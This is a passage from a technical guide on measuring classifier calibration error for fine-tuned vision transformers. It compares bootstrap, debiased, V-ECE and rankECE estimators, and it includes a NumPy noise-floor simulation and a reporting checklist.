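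This interval fails for a well-calibrated model. If $g$ is zero everywhere, $\sigma$ is zero too, and the random error in $T$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. The lower end can also be negative, which is impossible for a squared error. Sun and colleagues therefore adjust the lower end when it is close to zero. They also include zero in the interval if $T$ is small enough for a calibrated model to have produced it by chance.

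In the worked example, the estimate of 4.6% has a 90% interval from about 1.7% to 6.6%, if the confidences within each bin are nearly equal. The interval would include zero only if the estimate were below about 2.7%. Even with 1,000 images, the highest plausible error is almost four times the lowest.

On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100, the intervals are much narrower. Sun and colleagues compared temperature scaling with focal loss, a training loss that gives less weight to easy images:

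| Network | Temperature scaling | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-40 | 5.20% (4.26 to 5.99) | 7.66% (6.80 to 8.43) |
| ResNet-110 | 5.84% (4.92 to 6.64) | 6.18% (5.27 to 6.97) |

Temperature scaling calibrated the DenseNet better, since the intervals don't overlap. The ResNet's intervals overlap almost entirely, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better for that model.

The method assumes that accuracy changes smoothly with confidence, that the confidences cover the whole range from $1/K$ to 1, and that every bin receives more and more images as the test set grows. Fine-tuned ViTs often put nearly all their confidences close to 1, so on a few thousand images many of the lower bins may be almost empty, which makes the interval only approximate.

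### Why a plain bootstrap goes too high

The bootstrap is a more familiar way to get an interval. It draws $n$ images at random from the test set, allowing repeats, computes ECE on them, and does this many times. The middle 90% of the results form the interval. This works for accuracy, but it pushes ECE upward:

1. The gap measured in a bin is the true gap plus a chance error.
2. The bootstrap treats the test set as the whole population, so it takes the measured gap, including its chance error, as the truth.
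3. Each resample adds a new chance error of about the same size.
4. ECE takes absolute values, so the two errors don't average out.

For a perfectly calibrated model, each resampled gap contains two independent errors, so it is on average $\sqrt 2$ times as large as the measured gap. With 1,000 images, 15 equal-mass bins and confidences near 0.8, the original ECE averages 3.9% and the resampled ECE averages 5.5%. The true error is zero, but practically every resample has an ECE above zero, so the interval excludes the true value.

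Bootstrapping the debiased estimator doesn't solve this. A resample usually contains several copies of some images, and pairing one copy with another adds back the $d_i^2$ term that the correction removed.

In simulations with 100 data points, Sun and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals contained the true calibration error far less often than intended when that error was small. They also applied the bootstrap and their own method to a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease from brain scans and demographic information. The debiased estimate of the model's calibration error was 4.52%. The bootstrap interval ran from 2.97% to 11.30%, which suggests that the model is miscalibrated. Their own interval ran from 0 to 8.27%, which does not rule out perfect calibration.

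Resampling is safer for comparing two models on the same images, because the upward errors in their ECEs partly cancel in the difference. They cancel less well if one model is much better calibrated, since its ECE has the larger upward error.

### Replacing the histogram with a fitted classifier

Ordinary ECE uses the same test images twice. In each bin, it finds out from the images whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, and then measures the gap in that direction on the same images. *V-ECE* separates the two steps. For top-label calibration, it works as follows:

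1. Divide the test images into five parts.
2. On four parts, train a classifier to predict from the model's confidence whether its answer is right.
3. Use this classifier to estimate the accuracy at each confidence in the fifth part.
4. Set $s_i = 1$ for an image if the estimated accuracy is below its confidence, and $s_i = -1$ if it is above.
5. Repeat this for each of the five parts and average $s_i d_i$ over all the images.

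$$\text{V-ECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(\hat p_i - c_i)$$

Ordinary ECE uses the same formula, except that each bin's sign is set using the right and wrong answers in that bin, so the bin's total is never negative. In V-ECE, an image's sign does not depend on whether the model classified that image correctly. For a perfectly calibrated model, the signs are arbitrary and the V-ECE estimate averages zero, provided negative results are not replaced with zero.

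A wrong sign lowers the estimate, so its expected value is never above the true calibration error. For example, if the model is overconfident by 5 points everywhere and the fitted classifier gets the sign right for 90% of the images, V-ECE averages 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4 points. Since only the signs matter, a fairly crude classifier can be enough. The default one applies temperature scaling and then a set of decision trees, and takes about 1.6 seconds per 1,000 predictions on a laptop.

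*V-ECE* includes a test on 176 two-class models for tabular data. Their true calibration error is unknown, so a separate model of how accuracy depends on the predicted probability was fitted, treated as the truth, and used to draw new labels. For absolute gaps, V-ECE was about as accurate as ordinary ECE with 15 equal-mass bins, with no statistically significant difference, but their errors went in opposite directions. Most estimators that reuse the same data overestimated calibration error in 69 to 98% of cases, compared with 13 to 34% for the versions of V-ECE.

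That makes V-ECE useful as evidence that a model is miscalibrated, since a high value is unlikely to come from noise alone. It is less useful for ranking models. In the same experiment, estimators that reuse the data ordered the two-class models better, because a bias that all the models share doesn't change their order.

### Comparing neighbours in the ranking

Chatterjee and Barber do without both bins and a fitted classifier. Their measure, rankECE, sorts the images by confidence and multiplies the errors of each pair of neighbours:

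$$\text{rankECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} d_{(i)}\, d_{(i+1)}$$

where $d_{(i)}$ belongs to the image with the $i$-th lowest confidence. Neighbours have nearly the same confidence and therefore nearly the same true gap, so the product of their errors averages close to the squared gap. This is similar to the debiased estimator with only two images per bin, and there is nothing to tune.

On average, rankECE is never higher than the true squared calibration error, and it is lower by at most $(V+1)/n$, where $V$ is the total amount by which the true gap rises and falls between confidence 0 and confidence 1. If the gap rises from 0 to 0.1 and returns to 0, $V$ is 0.2, and the shortfall on the 3,669 images of Pets is at most 0.0003. If the true root mean square error is 5%, the square root of the average rankECE is at least 4.7%.

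Narrow comparisons help if the gap changes direction many times. In an example from Chatterjee and Barber, the gap is always 20 points but alternates between overconfidence and underconfidence over 25 full cycles. Even with unlimited data, ten bins can't show a root mean square error above 12.6%. With as many images as Pets has, the average rankECE corresponds to at least 18.5%. However, a ViT's accuracy seems unlikely to oscillate like this.

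The cost is noise. Chatterjee and Barber turn rankECE into a test that declares a model miscalibrated if

$$\frac{\sqrt n\;\text{rankECE}}{\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i \hat p_i^2(1-\hat p_i)^2}} > 1.64$$

A calibrated model fails this test about 5% of the time on a large test set. On Pets, with confidences near 0.8, the threshold is a root mean square error of 6.6%. The same calculation gives about 2% for the debiased estimator with 15 equal-mass bins. If the gap varies smoothly, as it probably does for most ViTs, wider bins detect miscalibration much better.

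The formula assumes that no two images have the same confidence, and Chatterjee and Barber extend it to cases where some do. The extended version may be necessary for a fine-tuned ViT, because confidences very close to 1 can round to exactly 1.

### What no estimator can guarantee

Two results limit all these methods. The first is that calibration error, when measured with absolute gaps, has no unbiased estimator. *V-ECE* shows this with a classical argument. Suppose a two-class model always gives the positive class a probability of 0.5, and the true frequency of that class is $\theta$. The calibration error is then $|\theta - 0.5|$. The average value of any estimator based on $n$ labels is a polynomial in $\theta$, but $|\theta - 0.5|$ isn't a polynomial because it has a corner at 0.5. The squared error, $(\theta - 0.5)^2$, is a polynomial, which is why an exact correction exists for squared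 gaps in a fixed bin.

The other result is the limit that Chatterjee and Barber give for the unbinned error, which more data can't get around. To see where it comes from, imagine two models whose confidences are all different but extremely close to some value $c$:

- The first model is right with probability $c$ on every image. It is calibrated, and its squared error is practically zero.
- The second model is always right at some exact confidence levels and always wrong at others. These levels alternate too finely for any test set to resolve, and a fraction $c$ of them are right. Its squared error is about $c(1-c)$.

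The two models' test results look the same, so any estimator gives both models the same average value. That value must be wrong by at least about $c(1-c)/2$ for one of them. This bound is the 0.125 mentioned earlier for $c = 0.5$, and 0.045 for $c = 0.9$.

This doesn't mean that estimates never converge. For any one fixed model, rankECE does approach the true squared error as the test set grows. But without assumptions about how accuracy varies with confidence, nobody can say in advance how many images are enough. Each method makes its own assumption:

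| Estimator | Gaps | What it needs for an accurate result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ECE | absolute | The gap keeps the same sign within each bin, and each bin holds many images |
| Debiased ECE | squared | The gap is nearly constant within each bin |
| Monotonic sweep | absolute or squared | Accuracy never falls as confidence rises |
| Interval of Sun and colleagues | squared | Accuracy changes smoothly, and every bin fills up as the test set grows |
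| V-ECE | absolute or squared | For absolute gaps, the fitted classifier finds the right sign |
| rankECE | squared | The gap's total rise and fall is small compared with the number of images |

The main experiments on these methods used convolutional networks, tabular models and text classifiers, so there is little direct evidence of how well the methods work on fine-tuned ViTs. For most papers, it makes sense to keep reporting ordinary ECE, so that readers can compare it with earlier work, and to show how much of it could be due to chance.

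### A simulation to run beside every ECE

The noise-floor simulation described earlier, which draws each image's correctness from its confidence, can serve as a test for any set of predictions. The Python code below needs two NumPy arrays. `conf` holds each image's confidence, and `correct` holds 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The code uses 15 equal-width bins, closed on the right.

```python
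import numpy as np

def ece(conf, correct, bins=15):
    b = np.clip(np.ceil(conf * bins).astype(int) - 1, 0, bins - 1)
    sums = np.bincount(b, weights=conf - correct, minlength=bins)
    return np.abs(sums).sum() / len(conf)

rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
sims = [ece(conf, rng.random(len(conf)) < conf) for _ in range(1000)]

print("observed ECE:", ece(conf, correct))
print("average if calibrated:", np.mean(sims))
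print("95th percentile if calibrated:", np.quantile(sims, 0.95))
```

For the worked example with five bins, the simulated ECEs would average about 1.5%, and only one in twenty would be above 2.5%. The observed value of 4.95% is far above that, so the model is almost certainly miscalibrated.

An observed ECE inside the range doesn't prove the model is calibrated, especially on a small test set. An ECE below nearly all the simulated values is also suspicious. For example, someone may have fitted the temperature, or a more flexible correction, on the test images.

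The code assumes that the images are independent. If there are several images of each patient, the code can instead draw one random number per patient, rather than one per image, and compare it with the confidence on each of that patient's images. Each prediction is still correct with probability equal to its confidence, but predictions for the same patient now tend to be right or wrong together. This usually gives a wider range, which is safer when the true dependence is unknown.

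### Adding a proper score

Unlike ECE, the Brier score and log-likelihood are plain averages over images, with no bins or absolute values of noisy gaps. A small test set therefore makes them less precise but doesn't bias them, and the usual standard error applies.

They also penalise a model that discards information, because they depend on discrimination as well as calibration, as the split of the Brier score showed. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, compared 21 classifiers on two-class tabular tasks. A baseline that ignores its inputs and always predicts the class frequencies had the best average rank on a measure closely related to ECE. On log loss (the negative log-likelihood), only three of the other 20 classifiers tended to do worse than this baseline.

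The two scores differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. If a ViT gives the true class a probability of 0.01 and a wrong class 0.99, the log loss for that image is 4.6 and the multi-class Brier score is 1.96. If the true class's probability falls to one in a million and the wrong class gets the rest, the log loss rises to 13.8, but the Brier score only rises to 2.00. A few extreme mistakes can dominate the log loss, which is useful if such mistakes are dangerous but a problem if some of the test labels are wrong. The log loss is also infinite if the true class's probability rounds to zero, so computing it directly from the logits is safer.

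The usual objection is that proper scores mix calibration with accuracy. If one fine-tuning method has a better Brier score than another, it may be better calibrated, or it may just make fewer mistakes. Ferrer separates the two with calibration loss, which is the improvement in the score after recalibration:

$$\text{calibration loss} = S(\text{original}) - S(\text{recalibrated})$$

Here $S$ is the average log loss or Brier score on the test images, and the recalibration uses other labelled images. For the ViT in Chidambaram and Ge's experiment, temperature scaling, which fits a single number, lowers the log loss by 0.086 (13% of its original value) and the Brier score by 0.007 (3%). These reductions are the calibration loss. Reducing most of the remaining loss would require a better classifier.

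Ferrer prefers calibration loss to ECE because developers can use it to see how much recalibration would improve their probabilities, which they can't learn from an ECE of, say, 10%. However, calibration loss depends on the recalibration method. Temperature scaling, for example, would miss much of the error if some gaps were positive and others negative. A bad method can even give a negative result, as mean replacement would for the same ViT (−0.793 in log loss).

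Calibration loss also requires labelled images from outside the test set. If too few are available, one can split the test set into five parts and recalibrate each part with a correction fitted on the other four, as V-ECE does.

### A reporting list for a fine-tuned ViT

- Accuracy and the number of test images, because a model that ignores the image can have an ECE near zero.
- The signed gap, because ECE doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low.
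- ECE with its bins, type of gap and any temperature scaling, because each of these can change the value.
- The average and 95th percentile of the simulated ECEs, because a calibrated model can have a high ECE by chance.
- Log loss or the multi-class Brier score, because it gets worse when a method lowers ECE by discarding useful information.
- AUROC for errors, or the error rate at the intended coverage, because a low ECE doesn't mean that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.
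- A reliability diagram with the number of images in each bin, because a point based on five images otherwise looks the same as one based on 500.
- Accuracy and the signed gap for each predicted class, with the number of images, because overconfidence in one class can cancel underconfidence in another.
- The same measures on images from another camera, hospital or location, because good calibration on familiar images may not carry over to new ones.
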